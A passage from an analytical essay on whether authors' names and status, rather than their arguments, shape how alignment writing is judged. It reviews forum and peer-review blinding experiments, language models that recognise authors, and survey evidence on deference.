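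Chance is a serious alternative explanation. The researchers chose the seven bands in advance, but they merged them into three groups after seeing the results, combining neighbouring bands whose effects had the same sign. This makes random differences look more consistent than they are. Of the seven original bands, only those with 10–19 deltas and with 100 or more had p-values below 0.05 (0.036 and 0.019), and neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for seven tests. If hiding the total had no effect in any band, two or more bands would still have p-values below 0.05 about 4% of the time. The results are therefore some evidence that hiding the total has an effect, but weak evidence that the effect varies between bands in this particular way.

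The top group is also small. Only 114 of its members had their totals hidden, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from almost zero to a loss of about 4.6 points.

The measured persuasion rates may also depend on whether challengers took part. Challengers in the middle group won 388 deltas from 6,662 challenged posts, or 5.8%, yet the average of their individual rates was only about 2%. The most likely explanation is that people who challenged no posts during the experiment were counted as having a rate of zero. If so, hiding a challenger's total could lower their measured rate by making them stop taking part, even if posters found them just as persuasive. Manzoor and colleagues note that hiding status could discourage users from taking part, but they don't list this among the limitations of their estimates. Analysing the posts that each group challenged would help to separate persuasiveness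 from participation, although hiding the totals could also have changed which challengers stayed active.

They also looked for signs of why status matters. Among the 72 challengers with at least 100 deltas, the drop from hiding the total was 6.5 points larger for those who wrote the longest replies than for those who wrote the shortest. The instrument study also found that reputation mattered slightly more in long replies. But nobody assigned reply length at random, and dividing 72 people into four groups leaves few in each. Among challengers with 10–19 deltas, length made no clear difference.

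Posters disputed more of what low- and middle-status challengers had written when the totals were visible, according to rebuttals identified by a language model. If that is right, status affects the discussion as well as the verdict. Challengers whom posters dispute more have to write different replies, so the text would not stay fixed after the first exchange.

### When readers influence one another

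Both experiments compare people who saw something with people who did not, which assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and it could happen on ChangeMyView whenever two challengers reply to the same post.

Suppose each of two challengers has a 5% chance of persuading the poster if both totals are visible or both are hidden. If only one is visible, that challenger gets more of the poster's attention, and the chances become 6% and 4%. In an experiment that hides each total at random half the time, half of such pairs will have one total visible and the other hidden, so challengers with visible totals will average 5.5% and the others 4.5%. The measured effect is 1 point, but hiding every total would leave each challenger's chance at 5%. Manzoor and colleagues acknowledge possible interference of this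 kind and leave it for later work.

On a forum that ranks posts by karma, the bias could go the other way. Suppose LessWrong hides an author's name from half of its members. The members who see the name give the post 20 extra points in the first hour. The post rises on the front page, where it picks up 15 more points from each half. The name has added 50 points, but the two halves differ by only 20, because the higher position also brought in votes from members who never saw the name.

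Visible scores could also let names influence readers who can't see them. In the trial of artificial early votes on a social news site, the herding that followed an upvote varied by topic and by whether people were seeing the opinions of friends or enemies, according to the abstract that gwern quotes. The influence of hidden names could therefore also vary by author and topic.

A site could reduce the problem by ranking posts for each half of its members using only that half's votes. It could also randomise larger units than a single reader's view, such as whole posts or whole weeks, but it would then have fewer units to compare.

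### Reading LessWrong without names

LessWrong readers have been able to hide names for much of the site's history. A kibitzer is an onlooker who comments on other people's games, and an "anti-kibitzer" hides names and scores so readers can judge a text without knowing what others think. *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer* announces a browser script that does this, updated by its developer about ten years after writing the original. The script replaces each username with a coloured bar, so readers can still follow who is replying to whom. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong and the EA Forum, has a button that does much the same. LessWrong also has its own setting that hides usernames until the reader moves the mouse over them.

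*Modesty and diversity* proposes that readers use such tools to hide names and scores while they read, vote and comment, then reveal both and form an overall opinion that takes them into account. If enough readers did this, it would keep reputation from being counted twice.

Most readers don't seem to want names or status hidden. One commenter on *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* hid this information after joining the site, quickly lost much of the motivation to read anything, and turned the setting off about a week later. Another considered the username perhaps the most important sign of a comment's quality, partly because a reply from the post's author means something different from the same words by a stranger.

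Comparing the votes of people who use these tools with everyone else's wouldn't be an experiment, because people choose whether to use them. Suppose members with the anti-kibitzer on upvote 10% of the posts they open by well-known authors, and other members upvote 15%. People who install a tool against popularity bias may be harder to impress, or may dislike the kind of post that well-known authors write, so they might upvote 10% even if they could see the names.

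Comparing each person's votes with the tool on and off would remove stable differences between people, but not differences between occasions. In the thread *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status*, one user describes turning the tool on when they expect to read many posts for a week or so, and when they have less need to save time. Their votes with the tool on therefore come from weeks when they read more widely than usual. The same user worries that publishing the comparison might reveal how individuals voted if only a few people used the tool.

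The concealment is also incomplete. One user reported that the updated script left names and scores visible on the LessWrong homepage for about three seconds before hiding them, and the order of comments still hinted at their scores. But the tools could support a real experiment if their users agreed to let the software decide, post by post, whether to hide the name. The results would apply only to volunteers, who may be more worried about bias than other readers, or less prone to it.

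### Proposals for a nameless period

Some members have wanted the forum to hide names for everyone. One proposal, in the thread on merit and status, is to make every post anonymous for its first few weeks and count only the votes from that time, perhaps with a second karma total for votes cast after the name appears. If authors then got about as many upvotes as before, that would suggest readers judge each post independently of its author.

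On the EA Forum, *The Forum should consider anonymizing names* (2022) suggested several options, from hiding a name until the reader clicks on it to a one-week trial for the whole site. People replied that names help readers decide what to read, and that authors behave better when their reputation is at stake. They also objected that many posts are job advertisements, fundraising appeals and annual reports from organisations, where the text makes the author obvious. This would limit a site-wide trial but matters less for a study of arguments, which could leave such posts out.

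But a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret. If an author averaged 100 karma before the change and 80 after it, the name might have added 20 points, or the forum might have had a quiet month. Authors might also hold back their best work until they could get credit for it. The second karma total wouldn't help much, because the people who vote on a post in its first weeks differ from those who find it later.

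Hiding the names on a random half of posts would solve this. After a week, the difference in average karma between the two halves would show how names affect both readers' judgement of a post and its reach, including the effect of early votes on its position. It would be closer to the whole author effect than anything Taylor and colleagues or Manzoor and colleagues measured. But posts with and without names would compete for places on the same front page. Readers might skip the nameless ones because they couldn't tell which were worth their time, or open them out of curiosity, and both habits would change if every post were nameless.

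Alternating between ordinary and nameless weeks would avoid most of this competition. But a year would give only 26 weeks of each kind, and one unusually popular post could change a week's average considerably. Hiding names would also remove useful context along with the author's status. A commenter on the LessWrong thread pointed out that many posts belong to a series or continue a discussion from elsewhere, and readers need to know the author's earlier work to evaluate them.

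### What a site would have to randomise and record

An experiment could use three versions of each post to separate the name's effect on how many members open the post from its effect on how they judge it. Some members would not see the author's name at all, some would see it only after opening the post, and the rest would see it both on the front page and in the post.

Members in the first two groups would not see the name before deciding whether to open the post. Those who opened it would therefore be comparable, and any difference in their votes would show the name's effect on judgement. Comparing the last two groups would show how many more people open a post when the name appears with the title.

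For that second comparison, the site would have to count votes per member shown the title, not per member who opened the post. Suppose it shows a title without the name to 1,000 members, and 100 open the post and 20 upvote it. It shows the same title with the name to another 1,000, and 200 open the post and 30 upvote it. The name raised the number of upvotes by half. But the upvote rate among those who opened the post would make the name look harmful, because it fell from 20% to 15% when the name attracted additional readers who were less likely to upvote.

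The site would need to record each time it displayed a title, the post's position and karma at that moment, and every click and vote. If it hid an author's name from a member, it would have to keep the name hidden everywhere that member might see it, including in emails, search results and subscriptions. Comments would be harder to handle because people often address the author by name. Some readers would also guess the author from the style.

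Some members would look up the name anyway. The site should still analyse them in their assigned group, because curious readers may vote differently and removing them would make the groups less comparable. Keeping them makes the estimated effect smaller. If 30% of members look up the name before voting and the name's true effect is 2 percentage points, the measured difference will be about 1.4 points.

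The experiment would need a large but achievable sample. Suppose 10% of people who open a post upvote it when the name is hidden and 12% do when it is shown. The site would need about 3,800 openings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If logged-in members opened a typical post 500 times, split equally between the two groups, the site would need about 16 posts, plus extra to account for the same people reading several of them. Testing whether the effect is 2 points larger for well-known authors than for unknown ones would take roughly four times as many openings in total.

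LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum don't appear to have published a randomised test of hiding names, although one EA Forum member proposed an A/B test comparing clicks and karma. The EA Forum's developers built an option for authors to hide the karma of comments on their posts. They made it apply to everyone in the discussion because they thought it would be bad if only some participants could see karma, and the same objection would apply to names. A reader commenting on *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* offered to opt in to seeing a few randomly chosen comments without their scores. If LessWrong also hid the names on those comments for members who had agreed to it, it would have a small version of the experiment by Taylor and colleagues.

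## How would a blinded rating experiment on alignment essays work?

Researchers can study how names affect judgement without a forum's cooperation. They could recruit readers, randomly assign each one to see essays with or without the author's name, and compare the ratings. Several journals and conferences have run randomised trials of this kind on peer reviewers. These trials are the best template for an experiment on alignment essays, although some of their flaws would be easy to repeat.

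### One paper under two names

The clearest trial used a finance article by two economists at the same university. Vernon Smith had a Nobel prize and about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42 citations. In *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), a journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the article and received 534 reports. Reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or no name. In the main comparison, the invitation named nobody, so reviewers agreed to take part before seeing an author's name.

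| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Smith's name lowered the share of rejections by about 26 percentage points compared with no name, and Inoua's raised it by 17. The unnamed condition shows that one name helped and the other hurt. Without it, we would know only that the two names were 43 points apart. Reviewers with more citations responded to the names about as much as other reviewers did.

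The trial also tested whether an author's name affects who agrees to review a paper, because some invitations named the author. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The last two figures are too close to distinguish. Those who accepted the invitation naming Inoua then judged the paper more mildly than reviewers who first saw Inoua's name on the manuscript. With this self-selection included, the harm to Inoua from being named was no longer statistically significant. Forum readers also choose what to open, so an experiment that assigns essays to readers may exaggerate how much an obscure name hurts an author on a forum.

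These effects are very large, but they come from one paper and one pair of authors, a Nobel laureate and a beginner. Few pairs of alignment researchers differ that much in reputation.

Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) summarises an earlier trial in which Kanu Okike and colleagues tested the effect of prestige with a fabricated manuscript. The supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 62 reviewers who saw these names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of the 57 who did not. Because there were so few reviewers, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, at roughly 4 to 33 percentage points. In Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike puts the effect on reviewers' ratings at around 1 point on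 a ten-point scale. The trial had no version with an obscure author, so it can't separate the effect of prestige from the effect of seeing any name at all.

Okike's team also planted five subtle errors in the manuscript to see whether reviewers read prestigious authors less critically. Reviewers in both groups found the same number on average, but that number was less than one, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference.

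### Trials with hundreds of papers

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment on real submissions to a conference on web search and data mining. They assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. They used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality, and checked whether the other reviewers favoured papers by famous authors more than quality could explain. The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, which would raise a 30% chance to 41%. They calculate that a paper would have to be 0.61 standard deviations better to gain as much.

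Noisy grades can make this method find bias where there is none. The scores of two blinded reviewers correlated at only 0.38, so the average of two has a reliability of about 0.55. If famous authors' papers were one standard deviation better than the rest, that much noise would be enough to produce the whole 0.61 without any bias. If they were half a standard deviation better, it would produce about half. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, simulated conferences without any bias and found that under plausible conditions the test could still detect bias half the time or more. They don't claim that the original finding is wrong.

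They also criticise how papers were assigned to reviewers. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted. Those who could see authors' names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for the blinded group, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. The people who read a given paper with its authors' names may therefore have differed from those who read it without them.

An experiment on alignment essays can avoid both problems. The experimenters can assign essays to readers at random and compare the named and unnamed ratings of the same essay, so they don't have to measure its quality.

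Newer trials suggest that the effect of names depends on the setting. Charles Fox and colleagues randomly assigned about 3,700 papers at the journal *Functional Ecology* to review with or without author names (Fox 2023, *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*). Authors from wealthy countries did better when reviewers could see who they were, while showing names made no difference for other authors. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes a trial in which 530 conference submissions went through both kinds of review. Showing names favoured papers with more senior co-authors, but the two processes shared only 40% of their top-rated submissions, partly because reviewers often disagree whether or not they see names.

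The last trial also provides modest evidence against relying on names to judge quality. If names were useful for this, ratings from reviewers who saw them should have predicted eventual publication better than ratings from reviewers who didn't, but both sets predicted it about equally well. The evidence is only modest because publication is a noisy measure of quality and later reviewers may have seen the names too.

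### Essays, readers and names

Unpublished alignment drafts are better to test than influential essays, because most people qualified to judge the influential ones have already read them. Huber and colleagues made sure nobody posted or presented their paper before the trial ended, so reviewers couldn't find the authors by searching for the title.

Suppose a team collects 20 finished drafts by well-known alignment authors and 20 by people few readers have heard of. The authors would have to delay publication and keep the drafts private, though well-known authors often share drafts with the people the team would want as readers. Authors may also volunteer essays they are unsure about. Nobody knows which drafts would have become influential, so the results would apply more to ordinary new essays than to the few that changed the field.

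The readers must be able to follow the arguments and recognise the authors' names. Regular readers of the Alignment Forum would be the natural choice. Machine learning students from outside the field would rarely recognise an author's style, but they might not know the names either. The invitation should not mention any author, so that nobody takes part because of a particular author.

The main comparison is between ratings of essays shown with their true author's name and ratings of the same essays shown without it. The unnamed ratings show how far the two groups of authors differ in content, and the change in ratings when names are added shows the effect of the names. The team should estimate this effect separately for each group, so that gains for one don't cancel losses for the other.

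A third condition would put another person's name on the essay. This could show whether a well-known author's essay would still impress people under an obscure name, which an unnamed version can't show. It usually requires lying to readers. If two people of different standing wrote the essay together, though, the team could avoid lying by naming only one of them, as Huber and colleagues did.

A simpler alternative is to have each reader rate an essay without the name, then reveal it and let them change the rating. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, analysed 451 reviews from a theoretical computer science conference that did this. Reviewers changed their overall score only 7.1% of the time, and the changes were not detectably related to the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers who already knew who the authors were changed their score 5.5% of the time, compared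 with 7.5% for those who had no idea, so most changes probably had nothing to do with the names. But people tend to stand by a judgement they have already submitted, so this result is weak evidence of what the same reviewers would have done if they had seen the names first.

### What to ask, and in what order

Each essay needs a one-sentence statement of its main claim, which its author should approve beforehand. A session could then go like this:

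1. The reader sees the claim, without the essay or the name, and estimates the probability that it is true.
2. The software shows the essay, with or without a name.
3. The reader rates its soundness and its novelty from 1 to 10 and estimates the probability again.
4. The software locks these answers. It then asks whether the reader had seen the essay before and who they think wrote it.

Soundness here means how well the argument supports the conclusion, whether or not the reader accepts that conclusion. The change between the two probabilities is closer than any rating to what people mean by influence. If readers move from 30% to 45% when they see the name and from 30% to 40% when they don't, the name adds 5 percentage points. Readers have to give the first estimate before they see the name, because otherwise the name could change the starting point as well.

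The Unjournal's experts agreed little about how much papers advanced knowledge, so novelty will probably be the noisiest measure and need more ratings than the others.

The team should publish its plan before it collects any data, as Huber and colleagues did. The plan should name one main outcome, such as soundness, the number of ratings, the rule for deciding who counts as well known, and the rule for excluding readers from the analysis. Otherwise, with three outcomes and two groups of authors, the team would have six chances to find an effect and could choose the most striking result.

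### How many ratings it takes

Suppose the team wants to detect an effect of half a point on the ten-point scale, when ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. This is half the effect that Okike reported. The usual formula for the number of ratings in each arm, meaning each group that sees one version, is:

ratings per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.5² ≈ 251

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

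The formula treats every rating as independent, but a harsh reader who rates five essays contributes five low ratings. If ratings by the same person correlate at 0.2, the team has to multiply the sample by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, which gives about 452 ratings from 90 people in each arm. Two arms need about 180 people and three need about 270. For comparison, 333 people voted in LessWrong's review of its posts from 2022.

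The team would need far fewer ratings, about 201 per arm, if each reader saw some essays with names and others without, because a harsh reader would then lower both averages. But readers would notice that only some essays had names and might guess the purpose of the experiment. Tomkins and colleagues rejected a similar plan partly because it might lead reviewers to compare how they were treating the two sets of papers.

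The number of essays also matters. A name may help one essay by a full point and another not at all, and collecting more ratings of the same few essays doesn't show what would happen with others. Suppose the true effect averages 0.5 points but varies between essays with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 452 ratings in each arm, the chance of detecting the average effect would be:

| Essays | Chance of detecting the effect |
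|---|---|
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 40 | 73% |

So even 20 drafts by well-known authors would fall short of the intended 80%. These figures apply only to well-known authors, and a separate estimate for other authors would take more ratings.

### Readers who recognise the author

The biggest threat to the experiment is that readers will know who wrote an essay without seeing the name. They may have read a draft or heard the argument at a workshop, or they may recognise a favourite example, a term that only one person uses, or the style.

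If 40% of the readers in the unnamed arm recognise the author and respond as if they had seen the name, only 60% are blinded, and an effect of 0.5 points would look like 0.3. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the team would need 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many ratings. This is roughly 1,260 ratings from 250 people in each arm, or 500 people for the basic two-arm experiment.

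Peer-review studies give some idea of how often reviewers recognise authors. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* reports that blinding worked for 73% of reviewers in an early trial. In the reviews that Shah analysed, 24% of reviewers said they knew the authors and another 19% said they could make a reasonable guess. Shah also cites a study of three computer science conferences, where reviewers guessed in 14% to 30% of reviews, and 72% to 85% of those guesses named at least one author correctly. At *Functional Ecology*, about 60% of blinded reviewers knew or suspected who the authors were, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right.

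| Setting | Share who recognised an author | Effect that remains | Ratings needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three computer science conferences | 10–26% | 74–90% | 560–810 |
| Early trial of blinding | 27% | 73% | 850 |
| Theoretical computer science | 44% (not checked) | 56% | 1,440 |
| *Functional Ecology* | 54% | 46% | 2,140 |

The last two columns apply these rates to the alignment experiment. Alignment essays may belong near the bottom of the table, because the field is small and its authors write more distinctively than scientists do in journals. Still, blinding had a clear effect at *Functional Ecology* even though about half of the reviewers could identify an author, so imperfect blinding can still be useful.

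Asking readers to guess the author shows how often they recognize who wrote an essay despite the blinding. The question has to come after the ratings so that it doesn't prompt readers to think about the author while judging the essay. It should also ask for a name, because many readers who feel sure they know the author will be wrong. But the guesses partly depend on the ratings. A reader who finds an essay brilliant may guess a famous author for that reason and happen to be right.

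The team shouldn't drop blinded readers who guessed the author correctly. Similar readers would remain in the named arm, where nobody can tell who would have recognised the author without the name, so the two arms would no longer be comparable. The team can more safely exclude people who had already read the essay, because it can ask about this in both arms.

Another option is to keep all the raters and divide the measured difference by the share who failed to recognise the author. If 60% failed to, a difference of 0.3 points would become 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 points. This estimates the name's effect on people who wouldn't have recognised the author, assuming the name makes no difference to those who would. The margin of error grows in the same proportion, so the corrected estimate is no more precise.

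### Language models that recognise authors

A reader can now ask a language model who wrote an unsigned essay. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her as the author of several short unpublished passages, one of them 125 words long, and of a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. The model failed to identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes named other people in their circle. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, but the model may have seen that book in training.

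Several LessWrong members have tested whether a model can identify an author from a piece of text, with mixed results. In *claude knows who you are*, some report that the model identified them from unpublished text on topics they rarely write about. One commenter had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from the subject matter than the style. Järviniemi, in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, got a correct answer about half the time from short messages. These are informal tests by people curious about their own writing, so they don't give a general success rate.

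Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, ran a more systematic test with scientific papers. They showed models only a title and abstract and asked which of five researchers was the author. One model chose correctly 42% of the time, while 20 graduate researchers did so 11% of the time. Random guessing would give 20%, so the researchers' lower score suggests a problem with the human comparison, perhaps in how the study scored ties.

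The models did worse when the candidates worked on very similar problems. In the hardest version, the model's shortlist included the true author 51% of the time, compared with 56% for the same number of names drawn at random (2.78 on average). So the models may have been recognising research topics more than individuals. Full essays give a model much more text than abstracts do, and newer models are probably better at identifying authors.

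Such tools affect the experiment only if readers use them. The team could ask readers not to and later ask whether they did, or supervise the reading over a video call. It could also check in advance how easily a model identifies each draft's author. But leaving out the easily identified drafts would mostly remove authors who have published a lot, whose names the experiment is meant to study.

The same ability makes models poor substitutes for human readers. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models rate 600 submissions under different descriptions of the author. Four of the models rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on a 0–10 scale when the author was described as a famous researcher rather than as someone who had published little. Averaged over all five, the gap was only slightly smaller when the models saw the full text (0.32 points) than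 when they saw only the abstract (0.39). *Prestige over merit* (2025) also tested identical manuscripts and found that a model acting as a reviewer rated work from less prestigious institutions only about 0.6% lower. Tests like these are a cheap way to try out a procedure, but they show how models respond to names, and removing the name doesn't blind a model that recognises the author.

### Rewriting the essays in a neutral style

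The team could make authors harder to recognise by having a person or a language model rewrite every essay in the same plain style. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic rewriting on blog posts by ten authors. A model described each author's typical tone, vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length, then rewrote the posts without those features. A program trained to identify the authors scored 66 out of 100 on the original posts and 26 on the rewritten ones. On short reviews by nine authors, its score fell from 77 to 21, but rose to 35 after the program was trained on rewritten text. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also reports that guided rewriting makes it harder to identify who wrote a news article.

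Even after rewriting, the program did better than chance, and Khan and colleagues suspect that it was partly relying on what the posts were about. An alignment essay may be even harder to disguise, because regular readers know who holds which position and will recognize an argument that only one person has been making for years, even in a different style.

Rewriting can also change what a text says. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, an article about human stupidity became a piece about patterns of human behaviour. Another model stayed closer to the original meaning, but with it the program's score on the blog posts fell only to 49. A small shift in wording may not matter in a blog post, but it can make a valid argument invalid. Someone rewriting Hubinger and colleagues' paper might replace "mesa-optimiser", a term the paper introduced, with a longer description. The description would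 point less directly to the authors, but repeating it in every paragraph would make the argument harder to follow.

The team would have to use the rewritten text in both arms, because if only the unnamed essays were rewritten, a lower rating could come from worse prose. The experiment would then measure the name's effect on a blander essay than the one people would read outside the experiment. If rewriting makes the argument less clear, readers may rely more on the name, and the estimate of the name's effect would be too high.

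A team with enough readers could use four versions of each essay (original or rewritten, with or without the name) and measure directly how much clarity is lost in rewriting. The authors should check the rewritten versions in any case. Readers may also mark a rewritten essay down because they suspect a model wrote it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) treats a human or AI label as a possible source of bias, much like an author's identity. Rewriting everything would therefore be a last resort, and light editing to remove self-citations, personal stories and acknowledgements would usually be a better compromise.

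### The ethics of false names

Before their trial, Tomkins and colleagues adopted two ethical rules: a paper's chance of acceptance should not depend on its experimental condition, and they would not lie to any participant. A rating experiment can easily follow the first rule as long as nobody uses the ratings to decide what to publish or fund, but putting a false name on an essay breaks the second.

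Researchers have run similar experiments on peer review. Tomkins and colleagues recount a 1982 study in which Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci, with the original authors' permission, resubmitted twelve published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented names and institutions. The journals noticed three of the resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. The study's ethics were disputed, and it didn't isolate the effect of the names, because no papers were resubmitted under their original ones. Reviewers disagree so often that some of the papers would probably have been rejected anyway. Williams's *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review* describes a more recent experiment, in which researchers changed the investigators' names on real grant proposals and found no meaningful difference by race or gender.

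Stelmakh and colleagues point out that putting other names on real papers is difficult because the authors have to agree and reviewers may guess who really wrote them. A reader who recognises one person's style under another's byline may also start to doubt every other name in the experiment.

For alignment essays, the person whose name the team uses should also have to agree. Readers would believe that this person holds the essay's views, for example that a particular safety method is hopeless. Some might mention it to colleagues or reconsider their own research before the team tells them the byline is false. The experiment would measure how far a false byline can change people's views on a serious question, and correcting it afterwards may not fully reverse the change.

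Warning readers that some names may be false would be more honest, but it would also shrink the effect, because readers would pay less attention to all the names. Okike's team told potential reviewers that a study would take place within the coming year and let them opt out, so those who took part had agreed to it without knowing which manuscript it involved. Huber and colleagues used no false names. They told reviewers before sending the manuscript that their reports would be part of a study, and 81% agreed to continue. Afterwards, the team explained the study's purpose to everyone who had submitted a report.

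Inventing an author would do less harm than borrowing a real person's name, since no real person would appear to hold the views, but it would still deceive readers. Researchers can already answer the main question by comparing ratings with the true name and with no name, so false names seem worth using only if co-written essays can't be used for the third condition.

### Publishing the drafts afterwards

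The experiment measures the name's effect on judgement but not on reach. An EA Forum member has suggested having a team rate posts without knowing who wrote them, then comparing the karma of posts that got similar ratings but had different names on them. The difference in karma would include the name's effects on both reach and judgement.

Raters might remember the author or karma of a post that is already public, which is why the experiment would use unpublished drafts. After the experiment, the authors could publish the drafts under their own names, and the team could record each post's karma a month later. With 452 blinded ratings of 20 essays, each essay would have about 23 ratings, and their average would measure quality much better than one or two people's opinions.

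However, this part of the study would not be randomised. Well-known authors may write about more popular topics, or in a way that forum readers enjoy and careful raters don't reward. The sample would also be small. Suppose that, among posts with equal ratings, the natural log of karma has a standard deviation of 1. With 20 posts in each group, well-known authors would have to get about 2.4 times as much karma as the others for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

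The same EA Forum member suggested having one person write several similar posts and publish them under randomly assigned pseudonyms. This would hold the writer's skill constant, but new pseudonyms would have no reputation, so the forum would have to let some of them build one. The member worried that the study would be disingenuous because it would amount to experimenting on readers without their consent.

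## What can researchers' own accounts of what persuaded them show?

Someone may read alignment essays, argue about them with friends, change their mind and take a job in the field without ever voting on a post or citing one. Karma and citations don't record any of this, but researchers can use a survey to ask people what they read in private, whether their beliefs changed, and whether they knowingly took a view on trust. The survey of citing authors also used direct questions to find out which references had influenced anyone. The answers are useful only if people know what persuaded them and are willing to say so.

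### Whom forum users deferred to on AI timelines

In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines (forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive). *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports the answers of 91 people. Respondents most often named themselves (their own "inside view") and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices hardly changed the results.

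The survey took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the list of names is now mainly of historical interest. Respondents also weren't asked why they deferred to the people they named. Someone might have named Cotra because they had studied her report, because of where she worked, or because their friends trusted her. The answers included both "Cotra" and "Bioanchors", the nickname of her report. This is close to the distinction between name and argument, but learning what the people who wrote "Cotra" meant would have required a follow-up question.

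Clarke and McCaffary list three limitations. Anyone could answer the survey, so the respondents probably weren't typical of the forums. The ranking doesn't show how much weight respondents give each person, so someone who relies almost entirely on Cotra gives the same answer as someone who slightly prefers her to Kokotajlo. Respondents may also have differed on what counts as deferring and what counts as having an independent view, since nobody told them how much checking makes a view independent.

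One respondent later doubted that they had held an inside view. They couldn't remember whether they had answered "inside view" but thought it likely. They described what they had then as confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. They also thought that the forecasts of Cotra and Kokotajlo had shaped their view even when they believed it was their own. So we can't use the number of people who answered "inside view" to measure how many were persuaded by arguments.

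The names people give can also make one person's influence look like several people's. Clarke, who launched the survey in the 2022 post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that some of the less popular people on the list were themselves deferring to the more popular ones. A commenter on the post gives an example. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain threshold, because smart people they trusted had said so. When the commenter asked a couple of them for more, the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. A survey that asked all of them for a name could have returned a dozen different names, all reflecting Hassabis's influence.

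### What machine learning researchers liked to read

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked about specific texts instead of people. They recruited 28 randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences and had them rate eight readings and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. Combining the three scales gave this order:

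| Rank | Author | Background | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning professor | Blog posts, "More is Different for AI" |
| 2 | Vael Gates | Social scientist | Talk on interviews with AI researchers |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Language-processing professor | Essay urging colleagues to engage with AI safety |
| 4 | John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | "Frequent arguments about alignment" |
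| 5 | Stuart Russell | Author of a leading AI textbook | "Of Myths and Moonshine" |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | Talk on current alignment work |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Researcher at a funder | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher | Talk on power-seeking AI |

We can infer little from the order of neighbouring items in the list. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, and a reader calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance 29% of the time. That calculation treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, but the same people gave both, so a paired test would be more suitable. The difference between the top and the bottom of the list is more convincing. Status may explain it, since raters could see the authors' names and repeatedly complained that they wanted to hear from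 AI researchers. But they also disliked material that seemed philosophical or speculative, so the content may have contributed too.

In the LessWrong discussion of the results, one commenter suspected that these complaints were themselves an effect of status, because the same claim seems insightful from a respected person and speculative from a stranger. The commenter proposed repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status was probably important but didn't expect to have the time, money or access to researchers for such a test. The success of Gates's talk counts slightly against the status explanation, since Gates is not an AI researcher. But the talk reported what about 100 AI researchers had said, and the raters knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet.

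The texts also differed in how controversial their claims were. Steinhardt's posts hardly mention existential risk, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that AI poses one. A reader can enjoy and agree with an uncontroversial text without changing their mind, so the least liked text could still have been the most persuasive. Several commenters wanted Gates and Burns to ask how much each reading had changed people's views. Even that would not have separated the effect of the author's name from the effect of the argument, because each argument appeared under only one name.

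### Writings that people credit with their careers

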